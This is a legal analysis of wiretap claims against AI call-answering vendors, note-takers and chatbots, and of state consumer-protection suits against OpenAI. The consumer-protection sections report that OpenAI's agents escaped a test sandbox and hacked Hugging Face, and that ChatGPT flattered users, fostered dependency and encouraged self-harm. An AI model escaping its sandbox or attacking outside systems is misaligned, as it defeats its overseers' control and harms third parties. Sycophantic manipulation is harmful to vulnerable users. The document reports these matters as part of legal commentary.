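Under section 631, a party to a conversation does not eavesdrop by recording it. In *Rogers v. Ulrich* (1975), a man taped his own telephone call and later played the tape to other people. A California appeals court found that this did not violate section 631, because "only a third party can listen secretly to a private conversation". In *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), a woman asked someone to listen in while she spoke to her former husband. The California Supreme Court held that this could violate the statute. It distinguished repeating a conversation afterwards from letting an "unannounced second auditor" hear it live, and added that the auditor could be a person or a mechanical device.

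An AI vendor resembles both the tape recorder and the second auditor. The restaurant is a party to the call, but the vendor is a separate company whose servers process every word. Section 631 does not apply to the vendor if it is merely the restaurant's equipment, but if it is a second auditor, it needs every caller's consent. The other elements are usually easy to allege, because these products transcribe and analyse speech as it happens, so whether the vendor counts as a party decides most cases.

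Federal judges in California have used two main tests to decide whether a software vendor is a third party. The extension test comes from *Graham v. Noom* (2021), which concerned software that recorded visitors' keystrokes and clicks on a website. The judge treated the software company as an extension of the website's owner because nobody alleged that it had used the data for itself. The capability test comes from *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023), in which another judge held that a similar vendor was a third party because it could use the recordings for its own purposes, whether or not it did.

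Suppose a restaurant hires a vendor to take telephone orders with an AI agent. The vendor keeps the transcripts, and its contract lets it train its models on them if the restaurant gives permission, which the restaurant has never done. A customer who doesn't know about the vendor calls and places an order. Under the extension test, the vendor is a tool because it has used the transcript only to serve the restaurant, so the customer's section 631 claim fails. Under the capability test, the vendor is a third party because it could use the transcript to improve its own product, so the claim can proceed.

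If the restaurant gives permission and the vendor trains on the transcripts, the vendor is a third party under both tests. If the vendor cannot reuse the calls and deletes each one once the kitchen has the order, it is probably a tool under both. The tests give different results only for vendors that could reuse conversations but don't.

The best argument for the capability test comes from the statute's text. Section 631 separately forbids using intercepted information, and the *Javier* judge reasoned that this ban would be redundant if a plaintiff already had to prove use to show that the vendor was a third party. He also noted that the court in *Ribas* had not asked what the listener meant to do with what she heard. A practical argument is that a caller cannot know what a vendor does with recordings until discovery.

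The main objection is that a vendor can become an eavesdropper because of a capability it has never used. The extension test also fits the comparison with a tape recorder better, since an ordinary cloud recording service may be technically able to read what it stores. Section 631 carries possible jail time, and courts traditionally resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, which is a reason to hesitate before extending it to unused capabilities.

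### Early rulings on call centres

The first important AI case, *Ambriz v. Google*, began with a loss for the plaintiff. Misael Ambriz sued in October 2023 over calls to the telephone company Verizon, which used Google Cloud Contact Center AI. This product can talk to callers itself or transcribe their conversation with a human representative and suggest replies. As *Google's Cloud Contact Center AI Records Customer Service Calls Without Consent* recounts, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in June 2024 because section 631 exempts telephone companies and their agents, and Google was acting as Verizon's agent. She allowed Ambriz to amend his complaint, and the new version also covered calls to other kinds of business, including a large home-improvement chain.

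On February 10, 2025, the court refused to dismiss the amended complaint. Google had argued that its product was a tool like a tape recorder and that it did not train on the calls without its customers' permission. The court adopted the capability test and found it plausible that Google was capable of using call data for its own purposes, because Google's terms said it could do so if the business client allowed it.

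The court also rejected Google's other defences, according to ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025). Google argued that any listening was done by its software, which is not a "person" under the statute. OpenAI makes a similar argument about ChatGPT in the Nippon case. The court answered that Google is a corporation, which the law treats as a person, and that it acted through its technology. Google also questioned whether a law about wires and cables covers mobile phones. The court replied that the statute also mentions telephone "instruments" and a smartphone is one.

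Loring and colleagues conclude from *Ambriz* that a vendor's ability to use the data is enough "even where contracts forbid" that use. This goes slightly beyond the facts of the case, because Google's terms required permission rather than banning use outright. A vendor that has promised never to use the calls would have a better argument, but it might still lose under the reasoning in *Ambriz*.

The case is still at an early stage, with Google's motion to dismiss apparently still pending. The plaintiffs are on their third amended complaint, and MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US wiretap case* (2026) reports that Google filed its final brief in support of dismissal in September 2026. The plaintiffs argue that Google had to get consent itself and cannot rely on the privacy policies of the businesses that people called, according to MLex's *Google must face amended US claims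 in wiretap case, plaintiffs say* (2026).

In August 2025, Judge Susan Illston adopted the capability test in Taylor's case and found that ConverseNow could be a third party (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). Taylor had also alleged that ConverseNow actually used the conversations. ConverseNow advertised on its website a "self-learning system" that improves by processing millions of conversations a month, and stated in its privacy policy that it used information to improve its products and advertisements. Taylor's claim would therefore probably have survived the extension test too.

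ConverseNow also argued that it was a party to the calls because Domino's routed them to ConverseNow's servers. Illston rejected this because callers dial Domino's and believe that they are talking to Domino's. Her reasoning gives more weight to who the caller thinks is on the line than to who is actually speaking. The question is closer than she makes it sound. Taylor knew that something was listening because it was answering her, though she allegedly did not know which company ran it. Unlike the listener in *Ribas*, who stayed silent, ConverseNow's assistant conducted the whole conversation.

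The claim under section 632 required a confidential conversation. ConverseNow argued that "there is no privacy or confidentiality interest in pepperoni, sausage, or mushrooms". Illston called the argument flippant and found that Taylor's name, address and card details were enough at this stage. She also readily accepted the allegation of intent, since ConverseNow had tailored its software to Domino's telephone system and could hardly have recorded the calls by accident.

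A federal court in San Diego followed the same approach in *Valencia v. Invoca* on November 17, 2025. Invoca allegedly records customers' calls to a business, analyses them with AI, and gives the business searchable transcripts and reports. Invoca does not speak to the callers. According to *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026), the court adopted the capability test but also found sufficient allegations that Invoca used the data for itself. Of these three decisions, then, only *Ambriz* seems to have depended on the choice of test.

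### The federal exception for ordinary business

In *Lisota v. Heartland Dental*, the plaintiff had called her dentist's office. Heartland handled the office's calls using a RingCentral telephone service, which allegedly transcribed the calls and analysed callers' sentiments with AI. The plaintiff sued only under the federal Wiretap Act. On January 13, 2026, a federal judge in Illinois dismissed the case under the ordinary-course exception.

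Both sides agreed that RingCentral provided an electronic communication service but disagreed about whether AI analysis was an ordinary part of that business. The plaintiff wanted an exception limited to interceptions with some real connection to the service, while the defendants wanted one that covered any legitimate business purpose. The judge found that RingCentral qualified either way, because it sold an "AI-powered business communications platform" and could not provide one without listening to the calls. He distinguished cases in which a company had intercepted messages to target advertising, a separate line of business.

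The plaintiff also objected that RingCentral used the calls to refine its AI. According to the defence lawyer Kathryn Cahoy, the court called this "at minimum incidental" to providing the service. In California, the same practice makes a vendor a third party. One problem with the court's reasoning is that a company could bring more listening within the exception by advertising it as a central feature. The court did not decide whether Heartland was a party to the call, and it dismissed the case without prejudice, so the plaintiff could try again.

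### AI note-takers

An AI note-taker transcribes and summarizes online meetings. The person who turns it on has agreed to its terms, but the other people in the meeting may not have. In *In re Otter.AI Privacy Litigation*, the plaintiffs allege that Otter recorded them without the consent of everyone present and trained its models on what they said. According to the law firm MoFo, they also allege that Otter showed participants no notice and left it to account holders to get consent.

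Otter responded that it only provides a service at the direction of the account holder or the meeting's host. In the summer of 2026, Judge Eumi Lee allowed claims under CIPA, the federal Wiretap Act and Illinois's biometric privacy law to proceed. She found it plausible that Otter kept conversations and used them for its own commercial purposes, including developing machine-learning models, according to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026). Those allegations would make Otter a third party under either test.

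The account holder's consent would ordinarily defeat the federal claim. The plaintiffs argue that it does not here because Otter intercepted the meetings for a tortious purpose, to invade participants' privacy and take their conversations for its own profit. Otter can reply that its purpose was to improve a product, and that the plaintiffs are relabelling the interception itself as the tort. A note-taker would probably also have more trouble than RingCentral with the ordinary-course exception, because it joins a meeting that another company's service carries.

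Otter's software can appear in the list of participants, but Granola, a competitor, captures sound directly from the user's computer. According to *The Wave Continues to Build* (Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis, 2026), Granola's website advertises that "Other people in the room won't know it's there". A Florida woman sued Granola in late July 2026, saying that it had recorded her in online meetings. She quotes the slogan as evidence that nobody in her position could have consented. She concedes that Granola can send a message to the meeting's chat or put a watermark on the video, but says that these notices are off unless the customer turns them on. She also alleges that Granola trains on anonymized meeting data by default under some subscription plans. Only the customer, not the other participants, can opt out of this training.

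In another July complaint, which resembles Taylor's, a California woman alleges that she called a Chipotle restaurant and that an AI agent from SoundHound answered, took her card details and kept the conversation to improve its models. She had heard a notice that the call "will be recorded". According to Bleicher and Landis (2026), in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*, she argues that the notice did not tell her another company would receive the call and use it for its own purposes. One of her claims is under section 632.7, which does not require her to prove that the call was confidential.

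The allegations about medical visits are more serious. In a case against Sharp HealthCare in California state court, a patient claims that the provider recorded confidential conversations with doctors using an "ambient" AI tool, which listens to the visit and drafts the medical notes. The patient also alleges that the notes contained false statements that patients had been told about the recording and had agreed to it.

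### When the chatbot is the other party

Plaintiffs have also brought CIPA claims over ChatGPT and xAI's chatbot Grok. Dinzeo (2026), in *AI changes the conversation around California's wiretap law*, suggests that Judge Lee's decision on Otter gives an early indication of how courts might treat these claims. But chatbots fit the statute less easily. A person who types a question into ChatGPT knows that OpenAI's product is receiving it, because nobody else is in the conversation. Under *Rogers*, OpenAI looks like a party, and neither the capability test nor the extension test should matter. Courts use both tests to decide whether a vendor is separate from the business that a person meant to contact, and here OpenAI is that business.

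A plaintiff therefore needs to show that an outsider intercepted the conversation. If OpenAI let another company receive users' prompts as they typed them, that company could be the eavesdropper, and OpenAI could be liable for helping it. In one pending privacy suit, OpenAI argues that the plaintiff agreed to terms and a privacy policy under which prompts may go to third parties, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). The argument would be strong if users had clearly accepted such a term before chatting, but courts have been sceptical of consent based on terms buried in general policies.

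Timing can also defeat a wiretap claim. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action alleging that people at outside companies review ChatGPT conversations without users' consent. If the reviewers read stored conversations days later, they resemble the people who heard the tape in *Rogers* more than the live listener in *Ribas*. A claim that OpenAI misled users about privacy would not face this timing problem.

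Section 632 has no exemption for a party to a conversation who secretly records it, but it protects only conversations that someone reasonably expects nobody to record. That expectation may be hard to show for ChatGPT, which displays a user's past conversations in a sidebar. A plaintiff might have a stronger claim over voice conversations, or over chats that a company has promised not to keep.

### Appeals, standing and a stalled amendment

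The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, has narrowed some of these claims without choosing between the two tests. In *Thomas v. Papa John's*, it confirmed that a party cannot eavesdrop on its own conversation. In *Gutierrez v. Converse*, according to Loring and colleagues, it ruled for the defendant at summary judgment because technical capability was not enough without evidence of an actual interception. That ruling damages the capability test less than it might seem to, because the *Gutierrez* plaintiff could not show that anyone had intercepted her messages, whereas the alleged interception in *Ambriz* is the transcription itself, and the capability at issue is the ability to use the transcript afterwards. Still, *Gutierrez* shows that a plaintiff who survives a motion to dismiss can lose once there is evidence about how the software works.

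A third Ninth Circuit decision, *Popa*, concerned standing, which requires a plaintiff in federal court to have suffered a concrete injury. The court held that routine tracking was not such an injury if the company had collected no embarrassing or otherwise private information. *The Collapse of Capability Theory* (2025) predicted that defendants in AI cases would lead with this argument, because the mere ability to misuse data does not injure anyone.

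The results so far are mixed. Otter raised the issue and failed to get the case dismissed. The Illinois judge in *Lisota* thought secret listening was close enough to the traditional tort of intruding on someone's private affairs, although he ruled against the plaintiff on other grounds. But in July 2026 a California federal judge dismissed *Thele v. Google*, which concerns Gemini features that Google allegedly switched on by default in Gmail, Chat and Meet. The plaintiffs had not identified any personal information that Gemini had accessed, and they could not seek an injunction because they could turn the features off. They have since amended their complaint. A caller like Taylor, who can name the card details she gave, is in a better position.

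Companies have also found a defence based on the type of telephone equipment used. Section 632.7 covers only calls that connect the types of telephone it lists. After a decision in *Guerra v. Papa John's*, Loeb & Loeb (2026) advise defendants to check early whether the business's end of the call used a traditional landline or a cellular device. If other courts agree, a restaurant could escape the section because it had replaced its telephones with software. That result would be hard to reconcile with the section's purpose of protecting callers.

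California's legislature could settle much of this. SB 690 would have created an exception to CIPA for commercial business purposes. It passed the state Senate unanimously but had stalled in the Assembly as of April 2026, and it could not have taken effect before 2027.

### Five thousand dollars a call

Plaintiffs prefer CIPA because of the remedies in California Penal Code section 637.2. A person injured by a violation can recover $5,000 per violation or three times their actual damages, whichever is greater, even if they suffered no actual damages. A court can also issue an injunction.

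A California pizzeria that takes 40 orders a day through an AI agent without valid consent would handle 14,600 such calls a year. At $5,000 per call, damages would be $73 million, even though no caller lost any money. A vendor serving 100 such restaurants would face $7.3 billion in damages.

These figures assume that every call is a violation, every caller joins a class action, and the court awards damages for each call. If the pizzeria's calls came from 4,000 regular customers and the court allowed one award per customer, the total would fall to $20 million. The current text favours counting each violation. The California Penal Code of 2015 provided for $5,000, and legislators added the words "per violation" in 2016.

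None of the AI rulings described above awarded damages. The figures matter mainly in settlement talks, where a defendant who is likely to win may still pay to avoid a small risk of ruin. Loring and colleagues report that some law firms file template complaints designed for quick settlements, and that many companies first learn of the problem from a demand letter.

### What companies do to comply

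The easiest precaution is a notice before recording starts, but it has to be more specific than "this call may be recorded". A careful restaurant would tell callers which company's AI service is answering, and that the company records calls and uses them to improve its products. Because CIPA requires everyone's consent, the safest practice is to ask callers to agree and to offer those who refuse a human employee instead. For meetings, MoFo suggests a visible notice to all participants and a control that lets any of them pause or remove the note-taker.

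A business can also sign a contract that lets the vendor use the recordings only to provide the service and requires it to delete them promptly. Under the extension test, such a contract should be a good defence if the vendor obeys it. Under the capability test, it might not be enough, because a vendor that keeps readable recordings can still use them. The vendor would be safer if it deleted each recording after the call or stored it in a form that only the business could read. Saladrigas and colleagues also recommend reviewing indemnification clauses, which determine whether the business or the vendor pays if they lose a lawsuit but do not protect anyone's privacy.

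A notice changes only the first few seconds of a call. Participant controls and automatic deletion change how the product works, and a ban on training changes what the vendor's later models learn from. None of these steps makes the AI agent better at its job. If a customer agrees to be recorded and mentions a peanut allergy, and the agent fails to pass it on, CIPA does not cover the mistake. A ban on training could even make such mistakes slower to fix, since ConverseNow says that its system learns from the calls in which human staff had to step in.

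## Consumer-protection suits by state attorneys general

Every state has a consumer-protection statute that forbids deceptive business practices in general terms, and most of these statutes also forbid unfair ones. A vendor may violate one if it advertises that its AI agent never gets a customer's allergy wrong and the agent then misses an allergy. Because the statutes are worded so generally, an attorney general does not have to prove that a chatbot practised medicine or that a vendor eavesdropped on a call. States have used these statutes against OpenAI more than any other kind of law.

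### Deception and unfairness

Both concepts come from the Federal Trade Commission Act. Congress created the FTC in 1914 to police unfair competition between companies. In 1938 Congress also banned "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", so that the agency could protect consumers even when no competitor was harmed. Deception and unfairness have since become separate tests, and a practice that fails either one is a violation.

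Under a policy the FTC adopted in 1983, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and is material, or likely to affect what they buy or do. The company need not have intended to mislead anyone. If a company advertises that doctors review its chatbot's medical answers, and no doctor does, the FTC could win by presenting the advertisement and proving that no doctor reviewed the answers. It would not have to find a patient who had taken bad advice. If the company had only called its chatbot "a joy to talk to", the case would fail, because courts treat vague praise as puffery that no reasonable buyer relies on.

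Unfairness depends on how a practice affects people, regardless of what the company has said about it. The practice must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Congress wrote this test into the FTC Act in 1994. In the 1970s the FTC used a looser test that depended partly on whether a practice was immoral or oppressive, and its attempt to restrict television advertising aimed at children provoked a backlash.

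Neither private individuals nor states can sue under the FTC Act. State legislatures began passing their own versions in the 1960s, and these differ. Iowa defines an unfair practice much as Congress does, and Arizona lets its courts use the FTC's interpretations as a guide. Montana's Supreme Court still applies a version of the looser test. Kentucky's statute defines "unfair" as "unconscionable", which courts usually reserve for grossly one-sided dealings. Kansas and Arkansas ban deceptive and unconscionable practices but have no general ban on unfair ones. An argument about a chatbot's design could therefore succeed in Arizona but fail in Arkansas on the same facts.

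### From warnings to lawsuits

State attorneys general started with advisories. In April 2024 the attorney general of Massachusetts announced that the state's consumer-protection statute applies to AI as it does to any other product, and that a company can violate it by misrepresenting how safe or reliable an AI system is. California issued similar advice in January 2025. The privacy group EPIC makes the same point in *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*: "No law has an AI exemption." That is correct, but it leaves open which claims about a chatbot would mislead a reasonable person.

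In an early case, Texas settled in September 2024 with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarizes patients' records for hospital staff. At least four large Texas hospitals were using it. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, and the attorney general alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate. A claim this precise is easy to attack. To be 95% confident of a rate that low, someone would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but it agreed to explain how it calculates any accuracy figure it advertises and to tell customers about known risks in its products.

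Kentucky's January 2026 suit against Character Technologies concerned a much less precise claim. The state alleges that the company presented its service as harmless entertainment while exposing children to sexual content and encouragement of self-harm. Other states could adapt the complaint to their own consumer-protection and privacy statutes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. They may find unfairness easier to prove than Kentucky will, because Kentucky has to show that the company's conduct was unconscionable.

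Groups of states also pressed the industry as a whole. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general asked technology companies to protect children better from chatbots and social media (Law360's *2025's Most Notable State AG Activity By The Numbers*), and the letter from 42 of them to 13 companies followed in December. By the next summer they were concentrating on OpenAI. Florida sued it on June 1, 2026. On June 12, New York's attorney general subpoenaed the company on behalf of 42 states for records on its advertising, handling of health data, methods for keeping users engaged, and treatment of minors and older people (eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). OpenAI said it was cooperating (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026)).

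In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fifteen states then demanded an explanation, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. This expanded a consumer-protection inquiry into a chatbot to include how OpenAI tests its models.

### Eight suits in one day

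On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. The suits are coordinated. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states share lawyers, and large passages of the complaints are identical. All eight attorneys general are Republicans except Arizona's Kris Mayes, a Democrat.

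The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public ChatGPT was safe when it knew otherwise. They allege that the chatbot has encouraged suicide and violence, reinforced delusions and given dangerous medical advice. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent and of creating a public nuisance by endangering residents' health (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*). They want penalties, as well as court orders restricting how the company tests its most advanced models.

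Some of the evidence comes from earlier private lawsuits. Opsahl (2026), in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*, reports that Iowa's petition cites parents who blame ChatGPT for a child's suicide, and others who say it told their teenage son that a combination of drugs was safe before he died from taking it. The states also rely on chat logs and whistleblowers. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, calls this shared evidence limited for now. It comes largely from material already public, and discovery could add a good deal to it.

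On the same day, the FTC reportedly sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are compulsory requests for information and do not accuse a company of anything. Each was more than 50 pages long and covered documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Later in October, Texas sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children (Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). California followed on November 16 with a suit under its Unfair Competition Law. No court has issued a reported ruling on whether OpenAI broke any of these statutes.

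### Arizona's case against OpenAI

Arizona relies entirely on its Consumer Fraud Act, and Zweifel-Keegan uses the state's complaint as a guide to the other states' theories. He divides the counts into five groups, three based on deception and two on unfairness. OpenAI's known answers come mainly from public statements, so some of the replies below are arguments it could make rather than ones it has made in court.

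The most conventional counts allege that OpenAI made false statements about ChatGPT's safety, its suitability for teenagers, human oversight of the product and its age rating in app stores. Arizona does not have to prove that anyone was misled or harmed, because its statute covers deception "whether or not" anyone was. But it must identify particular statements and show that each was likely to mislead when OpenAI made it. This should be easier for specific claims such as the age rating, because the store's own criteria determine whether an app is suitable for a 12-year-old, and parents plainly care about that.

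"Safe" is harder to define. OpenAI has responded that no system is perfect, and a reasonable buyer of a "safe" car doesn't expect it never to crash. Arizona would have a much stronger case if internal tests showed that ChatGPT often failed in the situations for which OpenAI had advertised protections. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT is meant for people aged 13 and over, that minors need a parent's permission, and that the version for teenagers limits exposure to self-harm, violence and sexual content (Levy 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

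That version appeared only in August 2026, and Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) points out that all of the states' allegations may concern earlier events. A later improvement would not excuse an earlier false statement, although it would weaken the case for an injunction. But the watchdog group Common Sense Media reported in October that some of the new protections do not work as intended. If that is correct, advertising them could be a new violation.

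Arizona's second theory of deception is based on omission. The state alleges that OpenAI hid that it used "dark patterns", or manipulative design features, to make users dependent. Its examples are anthropomorphism, which makes the chatbot seem human, and sycophancy. Arizona's statute requires proof that the company intended people to rely on the omission. The state must also show that the features were hidden, which OpenAI can reasonably dispute. In April 2025 the company withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days and publicly explained that the model had become too flattering. This helps Arizona prove that OpenAI knew about the problem, but makes it harder to argue that the company concealed it.

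On dependency, OpenAI says that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that it reminds people to take breaks during long sessions. But the average can be low even if a few teenagers use ChatGPT heavily, and those are the teenagers the states are worried about. If 95 teenagers in 100 used it for 10 minutes a day and the other five for an hour and a half, the average would be 14 minutes.

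In the first group of unfairness counts, Arizona alleges that OpenAI designed a dangerous and addictive product without adequate testing or age checks. Deaths are a substantial injury, but the state must show that the design caused them, a problem that a deception claim avoids. It must also show that users could not reasonably have avoided the harm. OpenAI can point to its rule on parental permission, and Arizona can reply that the rule means little if a child can get past it by typing a false date of birth.

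How the court weighs the benefits may depend on how it describes the practice. If it describes the practice as offering ChatGPT to teenagers at all, OpenAI can count everything they learn from it, and OpenAI says that nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to it for learning, information, skills or productivity. If the court describes the practice as offering ChatGPT without checking ages, only the benefits of not checking count, such as convenience and privacy. Arizona should prefer the narrower description, which is also fairer because OpenAI could check ages without shutting down ChatGPT.

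Arizona also calls it unfair to offer medical, legal and accounting advice that is "unlicensed, unverified, and often inaccurate". This claim avoids the dispute in the Nippon case about whether drafting a motion counts as practising law. But lacking a licence does not by itself injure anyone, so the state has to base its claim on the inaccuracy. It would need evidence of how often the advice is wrong, how much harm it causes, and whether warnings were enough to let users protect themselves. OpenAI already tells users not to rely on ChatGPT in place of a professional.

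The benefits are a serious obstacle here too, because many users would otherwise have had no advice. A court would have to compare the people hurt by wrong answers with those helped by right ones, and nobody has good figures for either group. Still, as in a product-liability case, OpenAI could defend itself by proving its answers are accurate.

The remaining deception counts concern the rogue agents. Arizona alleges that OpenAI failed to secure its sandboxes, the isolated environments in which it tests models, and hid the resulting hacking incidents from consumers. Arizona's statute covers deception in connection with the sale or advertisement of a product, but Hugging Face, which suffered the attack, was not deceived into buying anything. The state would therefore have to argue that a person choosing a chatbot cares how its maker tests other, unreleased models. Some people surely do, particularly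 if the company has advertised itself as careful, but this argument is further from ordinary false advertising than anything else in the complaint.

A concrete promise by OpenAI would help Arizona's case. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. It also reports OpenAI's position that it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI could not have hidden the attack before it knew about it, so Arizona needs to show either that OpenAI missed obvious signs or that it kept quiet after it found out. OpenAI says it is reviewing its "misaligned models" and has found nothing close to the July incident.

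### Additional claims in Arkansas, Montana and Iowa

Arkansas also sues under its Children and Teens' Online Privacy Protection Act, alleging that OpenAI collects children's data without proper age checks, keeps it too long and uses it for targeted advertising. It also claims negligence and defective design. These claims matter more in Arkansas than in Arizona because Arkansas has no general ban on unfair practices. The complaint is 73 pages long and names eight OpenAI companies (Stan, 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*).

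Montana also relies on its general privacy law, alleging that OpenAI took minors' data and precise locations without consent. The law's most unusual provision bars companies from using a design feature that significantly increases or prolongs a minor's use of an online service without consent from the minor or, for a child, a parent. The state doesn't have to prove that a statement was false or weigh harms against benefits. If it can show that a feature such as flattery keeps teenagers talking much longer, OpenAI will need proof of consent. OpenAI could answer that a useful chatbot also keeps people talking, and the court would then have to decide whether "design feature" covers a model's general manner of conversation.

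Iowa's complaint has a separate count on OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, so the state does not have to treat the Hugging Face attack solely as false advertising. The complaint also emphasizes older residents. Iowa says OpenAI tries to attract them with events that teach them to use AI. Harm to older people can lead to higher penalties in Iowa.

### What counts as one violation

The maximum civil penalties per violation look small beside OpenAI's revenue. Arkansas is seeking $10,000 per violation and another $10,000 for each one that hurt an older or disabled person. Florida is seeking up to $10,000, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. Arizona allows up to $10,000, but only for wilful violations, including those the company should have known were unlawful. The limit is $40,000 in Iowa, $5,000 in Idaho, and $2,000 in Kentucky,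 or $10,000 in Kentucky if the conduct is directed at someone aged 60 or over.

The total penalty depends far more on the number of violations than on the maximum for each. Suppose OpenAI had published one false sentence about safety on its website and 100,000 people in Arkansas had read it. OpenAI could owe at most $10,000 if the court counted the sentence as one violation, but up to $1 billion if it counted each reader separately. A court could also count each day the sentence stayed online, each person who signed up, or each conversation in which the product didn't behave as the sentence claimed.

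Two cases over the antipsychotic drug Risperdal show how much the results can vary. In 2012 an Arkansas judge fined a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary $11.4 million under the Deceptive Trade Practices Act, the same law the state is now using against OpenAI. The fine was $2,500 for each of 4,569 letters to doctors that allegedly played down the drug's risks. The state's Supreme Court reversed the judgment two years later because the jury had seen inadmissible evidence. In South Carolina, a judge penalized the letters, sales visits and more than 500,000 sample boxes with a misleading label, for a total of $327 million. The state's highest court cut that to $124 million.

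A letter or a box is at least a distinct object. States would like to count each chatbot subscription or download the same way, since each customer received the claim along with the product. OpenAI will probably answer that one advertising campaign is one practice, however many people see it. Iowa's legislature has largely decided the point in the company's favour by providing that conduct does not become several violations merely because a company repeats it to more than one person. Iowa's $40,000 penalty per violation could therefore add up to much less than Idaho's $5,000.

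Courts count each customer because a penalty should grow with the number of people exposed. Otherwise a company with 50 million users would pay no more than one with 500. But multiplication can produce totals unrelated to the harm, and the US Constitution prohibits excessive fines. Judges can choose any amount below the maximum, and the South Carolina judge did, charging $300 per box and $4,000 per letter. This discretion lets judges avoid absurd totals, but it leaves companies with little idea beforehand of what a false claim will cost.

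### Complying by promising less

Deception law punishes a gap between what a company says about a product and what the product does. A company can close the gap by improving the product or, much more quickly, by lowering its claims. If OpenAI deleted every statement that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers and warned that it may give dangerous advice, most of Arizona's deception claims would not apply to its future conduct, even if the model stayed the same.

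The states' own evidence could encourage AI companies to promise and disclose less. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the complaints cite OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to spend a larger share of its computing power on safety research. If the allegation is true, OpenAI deserves criticism. But a competitor that never made such a pledge can't be accused of breaking it, and its lawyers may advise against making one now. They may also advise against publishing test results, because an attorney general can later call any published figure misleading.

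A company can reduce its promises only so far. Parents, schools and hospitals want assurances before they buy, and a chatbot with a warning about suicide would be hard to sell to a school. A company can also deceive by omission, because marketing a homework helper to teenagers implies that it is reasonably fit for them. Some disclosures are also compulsory. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and forbids them to make materially false statements about following it.

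Deception law also encourages companies to test their products before making claims about them, because they need a reasonable basis for any objective claim when they make it. The Pieces settlement adds to this incentive because a hospital that learns how the company calculated its error rate can compare it with a competitor's, and the better product should benefit. This depends on customers being able to interpret the figures. Hospitals have staff who can do that, but a 14-year-old using ChatGPT doesn't read accuracy metrics.

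### Whether unfairness fills the gap

A company can act unfairly by staying silent, because unfairness does not depend on advertising. In 1984 the FTC decided a case against International Harvester, whose petrol tractors could spray hot fuel at a driver who opened the fuel cap while the engine was running. The accidents were rare but caused serious burns and at least one death. The FTC found that failing to mention such a small risk was not deceptive, but that it was unfair, because farmers could not avoid a danger they did not know about and a proper warning would have cost very little.

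International Harvester's fault was its failure to warn, so it could have complied by adding a warning, without redesigning the tractor. A chatbot company might try the same thing. If ChatGPT clearly told every adult user that its medical advice is often wrong, a judge could decide that users who followed it anyway could reasonably have avoided the injury.

This argument is much weaker for children and for people experiencing a delusion or a suicidal crisis. A warning doesn't help someone who can't act on it, particularly if the chatbot then contradicts it for three hours. For these users, the law on unfair practices can require a change in the product itself, such as reliable age checks or a model that stops encouraging a delusion. The states have their best chance of improving safety in these cases, if they can prove that a workable safeguard existed and that OpenAI didn't use it.

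The attorneys general must also persuade a court to weigh injuries against benefits. Altman gave them an easy remark to attack when, according to Opsahl, he told Politico that the world should put up with "some bad things happening" in return for what AI offers. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, quoted the remark when she announced her suit and replied that "we refuse to accept that". Altman's position is closer to the law than Bird's, because an unfairness test that weighs benefits necessarily accepts some injuries. No one would apply Bird's standard to cars or medicines. But the test applies to the particular practice, so the benefits of ChatGPT as a whole do not excuse an injury that OpenAI could have prevented cheaply while keeping nearly all of those benefits.

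Arizona and Iowa can bring an unfairness claim of this kind, and Montana's looser test may be even easier to meet. Kansas and Arkansas would have to argue that the design is unconscionable, a doctrine about grossly one-sided dealings that does not easily apply to a free chatbot anyone can close. Arkansas also has its defective-design claim, but it will have to prove that the design caused the injury, and it would face the same difficulties as a bereaved family suing in the same court.

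## California's Unfair Competition Law

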